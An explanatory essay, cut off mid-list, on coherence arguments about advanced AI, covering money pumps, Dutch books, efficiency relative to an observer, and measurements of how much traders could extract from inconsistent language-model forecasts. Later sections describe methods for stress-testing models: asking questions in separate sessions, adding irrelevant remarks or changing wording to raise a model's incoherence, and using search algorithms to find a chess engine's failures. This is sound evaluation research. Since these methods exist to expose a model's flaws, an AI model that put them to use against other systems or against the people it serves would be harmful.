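# Exploitability relative to the observer in arguments about AI coherence

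## What does it mean for an AI to be coherent, and for someone to exploit it?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. An agent is coherent if its beliefs and preferences fit together as probability theory and expected utility theory require. An agent whose preferences run in a circle, or whose probabilities are inconsistent, may accept a series of trades that leaves it poorer whatever happens. Whoever takes the other side of those trades gains what the agent loses.

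Writers on AI safety have used this link between incoherence and loss to forecast how advanced AI systems will behave. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a system able to improve itself would try to remove as many weaknesses of this kind as it could. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, argues more cautiously that highly optimised systems will at least look coherent to people, who will be unable to name an inconsistency in advance. This claim covers only how systems look to people. Another AI system might still find an inconsistency that no person can, or the inconsistency might come to light in a situation unlike any the system has met before.

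### Expected utility

Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent maximises expected utility by assigning a utility to each possible outcome and a probability to each outcome under each action. It then takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities.

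Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses fruit to show how expected utility is calculated. An agent values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. Someone offers it a gamble on a fair coin in exchange for one apple. The agent gets one orange if the coin lands heads and three plums if it lands tails. Measured in apples, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so the agent should accept. If the agent got nothing for tails, the expected utility would be exactly 1 and the agent would be indifferent.

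The agent need not do this sum or contain any such numbers. Arbital gives the example of a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible, and who would find it indecent to put a price on a life. If he succeeds, his choices will still look as though he had set a price (setting aside options too large for his budget). He will have funded everything that saves more than one life per $500,000, say, and refused everything that saves fewer. If no single price fits his choices, he could have saved more people by spending the same money differently. Coherence in this sense is a property of the whole pattern of choices, so a neural network could have it without a utility function written anywhere in its code.

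### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. The standard illustration uses taxis. Omohundro gave an early version, with a driver who circles between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley and wastes time and energy. Arbital put prices on it:

- The agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, and when in Berkeley will pay $50 for a ride to San Francisco.
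- It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, and will pay $50 for that ride too.
- It prefers Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay another $50 to get there.

After three rides, the agent is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer than if it had stayed home. Each ride looked like an improvement at the time, and the agent may now be willing to buy all three again. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would stop the money pump, but the argument doesn't determine which ranking the agent should adopt.

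The example works only if the agent cares about money, or about something money buys, and its preferences between the cities stay the same throughout the trip. The essay *Consistencies as meta preferences* points out that a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose will sensibly pay to travel the same loop. That person's preferences are about being in the right city at the right time, and they are not circular. AI Impacts notes more generally that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. So nobody can diagnose a money pump from an agent's movements without also making a claim about what the agent values, usually the modest one that it would rather have more money than less and does not care about taxi rides for their own sake.

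### The Dutch book

The corresponding trap for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a case with two bets. One costs $0.50 and pays $1 if it rains today, and the other costs $0.60 and pays $1 if it does not. An agent that thinks rain 50% likely and no rain 60% likely will regard both prices as fair. If it buys both for $1.10, it loses $0.10 whether or not it rains, because exactly one of the bets will pay $1.

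If the agent's two probabilities had summed to less than one, the bookmaker would have bought the bets instead of selling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that, for any betting prices that break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. Conversely, prices that obey the axioms allow no such set, given suitable limits on which bets count. For beliefs, then, coherence and immunity to Dutch books are nearly equivalent. The matching claim about preferences is more contested. The usual argument is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when another available strategy was better by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem establishes this.

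Some Dutch books are harder to spot than the one about rain. Arbital describes an agent that prices three tickets using its probabilities. It assigns 0.60 to an event Q, 0.70 to a second event R if Q happens, and 0.20 to both happening. Given the first two figures, the third should be 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The second kind of ticket is refunded if Q does not happen. An opponent who sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third makes $4 if Q does not happen and $1 if it does, whether or not R happens. Any two of these prices are compatible with each other, so an opponent who compared them only two at a time would find no contradiction to exploit.

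An agent can also be open to a sure loss and never suffer one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to take advantage. For example, if an agent gives 50% to a statement that is a theorem of logic, it will accept 50 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar, but only someone who knows the theorem can buy that ticket with confidence.

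### Three ways to lose

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts a system as exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. People ordinarily use the word more loosely, for losses with quite different causes.

The strictest case is a guaranteed loss, which occurs in every possible outcome and comes from inconsistent preferences or beliefs. The taxi rides and rain bets are both examples. The opponent in the rain example needs to know the agent's prices and some arithmetic, but nothing about the weather.

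An agent can also be coherent and still lose money steadily. Suppose it now prices rain at $0.50 and no rain at $0.50, in a town where it rains on seven days out of ten. The prices sum to a dollar, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it. But a neighbour who has noticed how often it rains can buy the rain ticket every morning. Over ten typical days the neighbour wins 50 cents seven times and loses 50 cents three times, a profit of $2, or 20 cents a day. The agent loses on average because it makes an error that someone can predict. The neighbour still risks losing on any single day, and needs to know about the world as well as the agent. Similarly, a player of rock, paper, scissors who chooses rock too often will lose over time to anyone who notices, without contradicting himself.

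Someone can get a poor bargain without being exploited. Suppose a seller who would accept $60 for a bicycle gets $65 from a buyer willing to pay $90. A better negotiator would have got more, but the seller has still gained $5 by his own values, so on Omohundro's definition nobody has exploited him. AI agents already make bargains like this. In December 2025, Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in which agents running its Claude models traded goods for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models negotiated better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not realise they were losing out. This result is evidence about bargaining skill, but a worse price is not in itself evidence that the weaker agents had inconsistent preferences.

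An agent can get a poor bargain because the other party is better informed, just as it can when the other party negotiates better, but poor bargains of this kind are harder to separate from average losses. Arbital warns that anyone who offers to buy and sell bets at the same price will attract customers who know more and choose whichever side suits them. A sensible agent treats the customer's choice as evidence and adjusts its price. Selling one cheap ticket to a meteorologist is a bad deal, but an agent that keeps selling them to meteorologists at the same price every morning is making an error that others can predict, and it loses on average.

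An agent's exploitability is how much a given class of opponents can gain at its expense by using flaws in its beliefs, preferences or strategy. It includes both guaranteed and average losses, but a bad deal counts only if a flaw in the agent caused it. Losing a game or overpaying for a bicycle is therefore not enough to show that a machine is incoherent.

### Efficient relative to whom?

Few people could check a powerful system for every inconsistency, but a weaker property is easier to reason about. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you in some domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict.

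For beliefs, this means that you cannot tell in which direction the agent's estimates will be off. A very capable AI would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the AI could use the same reasoning that led you to that correction. Arbital calls this epistemic efficiency and compares it to the stock market. Share prices of large companies are often wrong, in the sense that they later jump or crash, but an ordinary investor cannot reliably say which of them will move 10% over the coming month, and in which direction.

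The counterpart for action is instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary player. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks, or that the move he expected is weaker than he thought. Likewise, if someone predicts that an efficient system will follow a certain plan, and you can see another plan that serves its goal better, you should doubt the prediction or suspect that you have misjudged one of the plans.

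Arbital deliberately restricts the chess example to ordinary players, because an international grandmaster with hours to think might still have found an improvement on the moves of the programs in question. Whether the same program counts as efficient therefore depends on the observer. Coherence depends instead on how the agent's own beliefs and preferences fit together. An agent can be efficient relative to you and still be incoherent, as long as you cannot predict the incoherence.

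Economists have long built this relativity into their definition of an efficient market. In 1992, Burton Malkiel defined market efficiency "with respect to some information set" (quoted in lecture slides by Franzoni, 2025). Observers can also differ in their computing resources. In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009) proposed calling a market efficient with respect to given resources, such as memory or computing time, if no strategy using only those resources can make a profit. A market may then be efficient for a day-trader but profitable for a hedge fund with more powerful computers, even when both look at the same past prices.

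Hasanhodzic and colleagues proved that a small difference in memory can determine whether a trader is able to exploit a market. In the simplest version of their construction, the price goes up or down by one unit each day. Coin flips decide the first two moves. On the third day the price rises if those moves matched and falls if they differed, and then the cycle starts again with new flips. A trader who remembers only yesterday's move has no profitable strategy, but one who remembers two days can predict every third move and break even on average on the others. They also showed that for any length of memory, there is a market that no trader with that much memory can profit from but a trader who remembers one more day can.

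An observer here is whoever tries to predict or exploit the agent. To describe an observer, we have to specify its knowledge, its computing power and the actions available to it. When the observers are people, calling an AI system efficient is a claim about what people can predict in the domain where they have tried. Both the observer and the domain can change. If people cannot exploit a system, what can we infer about how it will fare against other AI systems, and in situations unlike any in which it has been tested?

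## Why does the argument take humans as the observers?

The observers in the argument are human because Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who set it out on Arbital, meant it as guidance for people who forecast how advanced AI will behave. He concluded that they should not depict such an AI as visibly and specifically incoherent. A forecaster who expects a powerful system to waste money on circular taxi rides is claiming to see a mistake that the system will miss, and Yudkowsky gives reasons to think the forecaster is wrong. He doesn't compare the AI with any other observer.

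### The argument in four steps

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Incoherent beliefs or preferences lead to visibly wasteful behaviour, such as paying for taxi rides that end where they began.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes waste that is cheap to detect.
3. If people can predict a particular incoherence in advance, the agent can compute it too, and will remove it if the damage is large enough to matter.
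4. So people will not be able to predict any large incoherence in a highly optimised agent.

Yudkowsky uses the taxi rides and the Allais paradox to show that incoherence is wasteful. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices on which many people depart from expected utility theory. Offered either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered either a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has zero utility, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, then taking the certain million requires u(1) > 0.9 × u(5). Taking the 9% chance requires 0.09 × u(5) > 0.1 × u(1). Multiplying both sides by ten gives 0.9 × u(5) > u(1), which contradicts the first inequality.

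A switch turns this contradiction into a loss. With the switch at A, the agent has the 10% chance of $1 million, and with the switch at B it has the 9% chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice, one for each digit of a number from 00 to 99, will decide the gamble. The agent prefers B, so it pays a cent to move the switch there. Then someone rolls the first die, and it comes up nine, the only result that leaves a prize to be won. The agent now faces a certain million under A or a 90% chance of five million under B, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. If the first die had shown any other number, the agent would have won nothing under either setting and would still have spent the first cent. However the dice fall, it ends up one or two cents worse off than if it had left the switch alone. (*There are no coherence theorems*, the essay that disputes the general theorem, would not need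 to deny that this agent loses its pennies.)

Optimisation can remove this kind of waste without anyone looking for irrationality as such. An agent may notice that it has spent $150 to end up where it started and change its habits. Its programmers may object to the bill, or a training process may reinforce whatever behaviour avoids it. Yudkowsky does say that the optimisation must be both strong and general, and humans show why he needs this condition. Human intelligence has not been enough to eliminate circular preferences, which psychologists can easily get people to state in the laboratory, especially when they hide the circle among other questions.

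Humans come into the argument through the claim that the agent can compute whatever they can predict. The same idea underlies efficiency. According to Arbital, an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a person or a human institution uses, and to consider every useful strategy that people can think of. This is a lot to assume about a system that is only better than people at most things.

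The agent must also be able to act on what it sees. Arbital gives companies as an example of how this can fail. A company's share price often rises right after it fires a chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had considered a mistake for years. The investors could predict the error, but they had no way to make money by correcting it, so it continued. An AI system could be in a similar state if one part of it could recognise a flaw but couldn't change the behaviour in question.

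### Why nobody should expect perfect coherence

Yudkowsky explicitly says that advanced agents won't be perfectly coherent, because no agent with limited computing power could achieve it. His example concerns a theorem, A, and a lemma, B, a smaller result that helps a great deal in proving A. According to probability theory, A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. Suppose someone asks the agent how likely A is, and it answers 60%. Later the same person asks how likely A and B are together. Thinking about B gives the agent an idea of how a proof of A might go, and it answers 70%. The two answers are inconsistent, even though the agent received no new evidence from outside and never held both opinions at the same time.

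An opponent who knew that this would happen could make money from it. Suppose the agent will buy or sell tickets at its own probabilities. The opponent pays the agent 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, then mentions the lemma and charges the agent 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true. Whenever the opponent owes $1 on the second ticket, the opponent also collects $1 on the first, and so keeps at least 10 cents whatever turns out to be true.

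The profit depends on knowing beforehand that the agent's price will go up. Someone who bought the first ticket without knowing how the lemma would affect the price would just be making a bet that the agent considered fair. This is why the argument is about what people can predict. Yudkowsky allows that someone who sees both of the agent's answers may well notice the inconsistency afterwards.

Yudkowsky also finds it plausible that there is some standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power, including rules for being uncertain about logic, that advanced agents will strictly obey as far as people can tell using their own computing power. But he can't say what the standard would be, so he rests the practical implications on the weaker claim about prediction, which doesn't require knowing what the ideal bounded reasoner looks like.

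### Where Yudkowsky allows that it could fail

Optimisation might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent and still leave one kind of incoherence in place. Suppose developers score a system on one negotiation at a time. Training would penalise it for wasting money within a negotiation, but might not correct prices that are inconsistent between negotiations. Yudkowsky adds that for the flaw to persist, the agent's own efforts to improve itself would also have to miss it.

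A system might also be powerful without being highly optimised in the relevant sense. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* describes a case in which developers run known algorithms with a great deal of computing power and somehow prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. The page considers this unlikely because the practical routes to powerful AI tend to involve strong optimisation already, and a powerful agent would probably optimise itself further. Either would make the agent highly optimised, so the exception requires that neither happens, and preventing self-improvement looks like the harder of the two.

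There could even be an undiscovered theory better than probability theory and expected utility theory, in which case an advanced agent might depart from both without making a mistake. People could predict a specific incoherence on these grounds only if they knew the better theory and following it led to something like going round in circles by taxi. Yudkowsky nonetheless warns developers against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if such a theory existed. He also expects that at least some possible mind designs are highly optimised and still look incoherent to people.

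Some flaws may do the agent no harm, so it has no reason to use even a little computing power to remove them. People might then predict an incoherence correctly, but they couldn't use it to make the agent waste resources or accept a worse outcome. This exception is unproblematic for a flaw that is harmless in every circumstance, but whether a flaw does any harm can depend on who is around. Inconsistent prices cost a shopkeeper nothing until a customer compares them, and then they may cost him a lot. If the optimisation took place before any such customer arrived, there would have been little pressure to correct the prices.

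### Could any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, restated the argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He wrote that even if a very capable agent leaves some failures of coherence in place because they aren't worth correcting, people will still be unable to notice any *exploitable* failures. On this version, people might see oddities in the agent's behaviour, but they wouldn't find any they could profit from.

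Shah then objected that an agent can look like an expected utility maximiser whatever it does. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. Define a utility function U(h, a), where h is everything that has happened so far and a is the agent's next action. Let U be 1 if a is what the agent would do after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. This works for a robot that only twitches, and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. If these agents maximise expected utility, then we can predict nothing about a future AI's behaviour from learning that it will maximise expected utility.

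The natural reply is that an agent can be exploited only if it values some resource. Shah says that nobody can exploit the twitching robot in any particular way, and that the idea of exploiting it doesn't make much sense because it hardly seems to have preferences. Yudkowsky's taxi passenger is different, because it also wants to keep its money. Once we specify the resource, the claim is no longer empty, because "This agent wants money and will not predictably pay $150 to go nowhere" could turn out to be false.

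I think this reply rescues the claim about exploitation and leaves Shah's main point standing.

Shah was arguing against anyone who infers from an agent's intelligence alone that it must have goals. That inference still fails, because we have to identify the resource from other information, usually what we know about how developers built the system. If they reward a trading program for ending the day with more money, each pointless circle of trades lowers its reward, and there is no obvious reason training would make it prefer such circles. Katja Grace's reply to Shah, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, relies on pressures of this sort. An estimate of exploitability must therefore specify a resource as well as an observer. A trader who measures the program's losses in money may find none, while its owner, who also cares about the firm's reputation,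 may find many.

### From "no human can" to "no one can"

Yudkowsky points out that the argument makes one more assumption after its four steps, which is that if people can't predict any specific incoherence in an agent, we can reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He says he has not yet seen a relevant case in which this fails, but that any such case would be another loophole. Forecasts about how the agent will fare against somebody else are a good place to look for one.

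If the argument works, the agent finds and removes every damaging flaw that people can predict, so any that remain are ones people can't predict. This protects the agent from any opponent who can predict only the flaws that people can. The agent is safe from other opponents if it has also removed every flaw they can predict, but none of the four steps addresses those flaws. The steps therefore don't show whether the agent is safe from an opponent with more computing power, or with knowledge that people lack. Such an opponent might still fail, since the remaining flaws might be too hard for anyone to find.

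A short proof in the comments on Arbital's page about efficiency shows where the argument relies on the observer being human. The proof assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. If a human could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too and would already have corrected it, which is a contradiction. If we replace "humans" with "every other AI system", the proof has to assume that the superintelligence is better than all of them at predicting its own errors. That is no longer true by definition, and it is most of what we wanted to find out.

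Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. The older program might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who might also notice that it moves its queen more often than winning requires. An ordinary person could find no such habits in the 2015 program, and could explain a move only by saying that it probably led to a win. Arbital specifies that this person has no help from a machine. With the help of a stronger chess program, he might find mistakes in the 2015 program's games. The 2015 program would be as good as before, but it would no longer be efficient relative to him.

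Logic offers a similar case. An agent may not have worked out all the consequences of what it knows. The essay *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* proposes that coherence requires such an agent's probabilities to respect the constraints it has discovered so far. For instance, if it has established that two statements contradict each other, the probability that at least one is true should be the sum of their separate probabilities. The essay justifies these rules by imagining a bookmaker who is just as ignorant of logic as the agent. A bookmaker who has proved more theorems may still be able to make a Dutch book against the agent.

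Even the most capable AI in the world could be exploited, because an opponent doesn't have to be more capable overall. In the example of the theorem and the lemma, the opponent only had to have worked through the proof already, and a weaker system that had spent a month on that theorem might have done so. The agent has to divide its computing power among all the flaws it might have, while an opponent can use all of its own on one. How often this advantage is large enough to matter is an empirical question, and the argument about human observers does little to answer it.

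### Why a weak observer may still use a simple model

People might do well to treat an AI as a maximiser even if other opponents could exploit it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argues against the usual case for thinking that an AI that avoids exploitation will maximise expected utility. A commenter on the forum post announcing the paper wanted Bales to consider the more modest claim that if a specific observer cannot exploit an AI, that observer will find it useful to model the AI as maximising utility. The AI might be a complicated and flawed process, but an observer with worse flaws may have no better model available. For example, a poor chess player may have no better way to predict an above-average player's moves than to assume they will be high-scoring.

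The commenter admits that the claim is a little circular. Exploitation only makes sense relative to some score, such as money or games won, and the observer will often have concluded that the AI is unexploitable by that score because he tried to beat it and failed. His failure is evidence that the AI can't be exploited, but only by the methods he tried.

To see the limits of the defence, suppose a club player finds the strongest move nine times out of ten, and a novice has no idea which positions she will get wrong. The novice should expect her to get any given move right. But if her mistakes are independent of each other, her chance of playing forty moves without a mistake is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. On average she will make four mistakes. So the novice can, without contradiction, expect no mistake at each particular move and several over the whole game. This hardly matters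 when she plays against him, because he won't see the mistakes or know how to exploit them.

Now suppose she is about to play a grandmaster who has studied her games and knows which endgames she handles badly. If the novice assumes that she always plays the strongest move, he will expect her to at least draw, and he will probably be wrong. That assumption was useful to him because it summarised what he could predict about her moves, but it contained no information about what the grandmaster could predict. He could see from the two players' past results that she is likely to lose, even though he still couldn't name any mistake she will make. Similarly, a forecaster may be unable to point to any flaw in an AI system and still have good reason to expect that another system will find one.

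## How can exploitability be measured for a particular observer?

The novice could see that the club player would probably lose to the grandmaster, but not how much an opponent who knew her weaknesses could gain from them. To measure an agent's exploitability, we have to specify what its opponent can do. One way is to represent the opponent by a trader class, a restricted set of betting or trading strategies, and calculate how much the best strategy in that set would win from the agent.

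### The best strategy in a class

Suppose an agent posts prices at which it will buy or sell bets. Let profit(s, w) be what a trader gains by following strategy s when the outcome is w, and let T be the class of strategies open to the trader. The agent's exploitability relative to T can then mean either of two quantities:

- Guaranteed profit: G(T) = max over s in T of [min over w of profit(s, w)]
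- Expected profit: E(T) = max over s in T of [average over w of profit(s, w)]

We score each strategy by its worst outcome for G(T), and by its average outcome, weighted by the true probabilities, for E(T). T must include the option of not betting, so neither quantity can be negative. It must also limit stakes, because otherwise a trader could double every profit by doubling every bet.

Adding strategies to T never lowers either quantity, because the trader can still use whichever strategy was best before. For the same class, guaranteed profit never exceeds expected profit, since a strategy's worst outcome can't be better than its average. The two can differ substantially. Against the agent in the rainy town that priced both tickets at 50 cents, guaranteed profit was zero, but the neighbour's expected profit was 20 cents a day.

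This ordering holds only when one class of strategies contains the other. For example, suppose one trader can combine any two claims, and another can combine any number of claims about a single company. Each has strategies that the other lacks. The first might profit from one agent and the second from another, so which observer is stronger depends on the agent.

Both formulas use the best strategy in T, but a real trader has to find it. A newcomer to the town can buy either ticket, but he doesn't know which one makes money. To describe him properly, we would need a class of rules for turning what he has seen into bets, such as "buy whichever ticket won more often last month". G(T) and E(T) are therefore upper limits for any trader restricted to T, and one who searches badly may fall well short of them.

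### Eleven votes round a table

Eleven people sit round a table, and each has secretly voted yes or no on a motion. For each of the eleven pairs of neighbours, an agent sells a 99-cent ticket that pays $1 if those two voted differently.

If we go all the way round the table, we end on the vote we started with, so the vote must change an even number of times. At most ten of the eleven tickets can therefore pay. A trader who sells the agent all eleven collects $10.89 and pays out at most $10, a sure gain of at least 89 cents.

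A trader who can combine only ten tickets cannot build such a book. If we leave out one pair of neighbours, the rest of the table is a line, and any pattern of changes along a line is possible. The ten remaining claims could therefore be independent, each with a 99% chance of being true. Every ticket would then be worth exactly its price, and every combination of bets would break even on average, so no combination can win in all outcomes. The same is true of any smaller group. The agent's guaranteed loss is therefore zero against traders who can combine up to ten claims, and 89 cents against traders who can combine all eleven.

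A trader can make an expected profit without combining tickets. Suppose he can hold only one ticket but knows how the table is arranged. He picks one of the eleven pairs at random and sells the agent that ticket for 99 cents. In the worst case for him, ten of the claims are true, so he has ten chances in eleven of losing a cent and one chance in eleven of gaining 99 cents. On average he makes about 8.1 cents, the same profit per ticket as the trader who sold all eleven. Combining the tickets makes the profit certain but no larger per ticket. The single-ticket trader still has to reason about the whole table to know that he should sell rather than buy.

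The example works for a table of any odd size n if the price is above 1 − 1/n. (For an even size, one of the tickets has to pay if the neighbours agree.) So for any limit on how many claims a trader can combine, some agent is safe from that trader but faces a sure loss against a trader who can combine one more. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola's result about markets and memory has the same form, with the limit on days remembered instead of claims combined. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models using a graded series of trader classes, with an adversary that searches for violations instead of checking a complete list.

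### What it costs to find every Dutch book

Checking an agent against traders who combine only a few claims takes a manageable amount of work. Suppose the agent has priced 1,000 claims, each about two yes-or-no facts. A group of five claims involves at most ten facts, which can be true or false in at most 1,024 combinations, so a computer can quickly find the best set of bets on that group. There are about 500,000 pairs of claims, 166 million groups of three and 8 trillion groups of five. For any fixed group size, the work grows as a power of the number of claims. Computer scientists call this polynomial growth and usually consider it feasible, although checking 8 trillion groups would strain most observers.

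*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that, by a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, checking whether a finite set of prices is coherent, meaning that it allows no Dutch book, is equivalent to a problem called probabilistic satisfiability. This is the problem of determining whether any probability distribution over the possible worlds gives each statement its stated probability. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

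Checking whether prices are coherent is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the prices are coherent, a small collection of weighted possible worlds always reproduces them, and anyone given this collection can check it quickly. When every price is 1, the prices are coherent only if all the statements can be true together. Deciding that is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so checking coherence must be at least as hard.

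The short certificate exists only for coherent prices. A trader who suspects the prices are incoherent may have no equally quick way to prove it, and may be unable to tell whether a particular set of bets wins in every outcome. If he placed the bets anyway, he would be gambling from his point of view.

These results concern the worst case, and an agent's actual prices may be much easier to check. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) addresses the related problem of running a betting market on combinations of events without leaving any arbitrage or risking unlimited losses. In the worst case this is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Kroer and colleagues still managed it with standard optimisation software on real bets about the 2010 American college basketball tournament,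 which had 2<sup>63</sup> possible outcomes. An agent therefore can't rely on worst-case hardness to prevent an observer with a good solver from finding its inconsistencies.

The number of claims in a Dutch book is also a poor guide to how hard the book is to find. A program that checked groups of ten claims at a much larger table would run for a very long time and find nothing, while a person who thought of counting the changes would see the problem at once. An observer has separate limits on how many claims it can combine, how much computing time it has, and how much it knows about the subject.

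### Betting against AI forecasters

Researchers have recently begun to calculate Dutch books against language models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Each model gave its probability for each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers. The researchers repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

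They then treated the probabilities as prices and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. Because gains and losses add up across bets, the best combination of bets can be found by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely.

In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges together. A trader who bought a third of a ticket on each separate range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would make just over 1.1 cents, whatever the stock did.

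Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit equals the distance from the model's prices to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single price. In the voting example, the eleven probabilities can add up to at most 10 if they are coherent, so the agent has to cut its average price from 0.99 to 10/11, or about 0.909. That cut is 0.081, the same as the sure profit per dollar staked.

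All 15 models were incoherent on this measure. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of a forecast, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Still, coherent prices can be inaccurate, as in the example of the agent in the rainy town.

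The trader in this test knows logic but nothing about stocks, and can bet only on the events in the list. Adding events to the list can't lower the guaranteed profit, just as enlarging a trader class can't. To see how much the profit would rise, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once. With separate questions about each stock, a trader with access to both sets of prices did no better than one who bet on whichever set was less coherent. When they added questions about what the two stocks would do together, the average profit rose by about a quarter of a cent per dollar. In further tests with a fixed number of questions, profits were larger when the questions were more closely connected logically, so the increase didn't come only from asking more questions.

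Exploitability also depends on how the trader asks the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. When the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the separate questions, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, its incoherence usually increased, and the most disruptive remarks raised it about tenfold. Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. An observer who can question the model in separate conversations is therefore better placed to exploit it than one who must ask everything in one message, even if they know the same things.

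In each of those tests, Andrews and Sarkar used the same remark throughout a set of questions. A trader who could change the wording between questions could use every strategy available in those tests, and others besides. A hypothetical model trained on equal amounts of text from two authors who disagreed about a claim shows what this extra freedom might be worth. The author who asserted the claim wrote formally 70% of the time, and the one who denied it wrote informally 70% of the time. A model that predicted their writing perfectly would assign a probability of 0.7 to the claim being asserted after a formal opening and 0.3 after an informal one. If those probabilities were used as betting prices, a trader could ask informally, buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents, then ask formally and sell the same ticket for 70 cents. The sure gain of 40 cents equals the correlation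 between style and opinion in the training text, which is 0.4. The loss comes from treating accurate predictions about text as if they were beliefs about the claim.

Simpler tests correspond to weaker traders. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for three kinds of Dutch book in the answers of language-model agents. They arise when an agent gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, gives an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, or gives an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 1. A trader needs only two bets to profit from any of these. An agent could pass all three tests and still lose 89 cents on the votes round the table.

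### Searching harder in the same class

Two observers with the same strategies available can find different amounts of exploitability if one searches better. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gave an early demonstration with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. The engine scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the score should stay the same.

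The score usually stayed roughly the same. Among 200,000 randomly generated positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Fluri and colleagues then replaced random generation with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising positions and keeps the improvements. Against the strongest version of the engine in that comparison, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as the random search. Both searches covered the same kind of position and applied the same test, so both had the same failures to find. A low failure rate in a random sample is therefore weak evidence about what a determined opponent would find.

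Giving the engine eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. These failures are inconsistencies and not yet losses, because nobody can place bets at Leela's scores, but some would make it lose games. In one position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68%, recommended a move, and lowered its estimate to zero after that move was played.

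Traders can also look for inconsistencies over time. The theorem and its lemma gave one example, in which the opponent foresaw that the agent's price would rise. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a forecaster coherent in this respect if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. Most machine-learning models don't update by the exact rules of probability, so they may fail this condition even when each forecast is fine by itself.

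Suppose an agent prices a ticket on some event at 60 cents today. It will see a new piece of evidence tomorrow, and by its own probabilities its price will then average 70 cents. A trader can make a sure profit in three steps:

1. Buy the ticket from the agent today for 60 cents.
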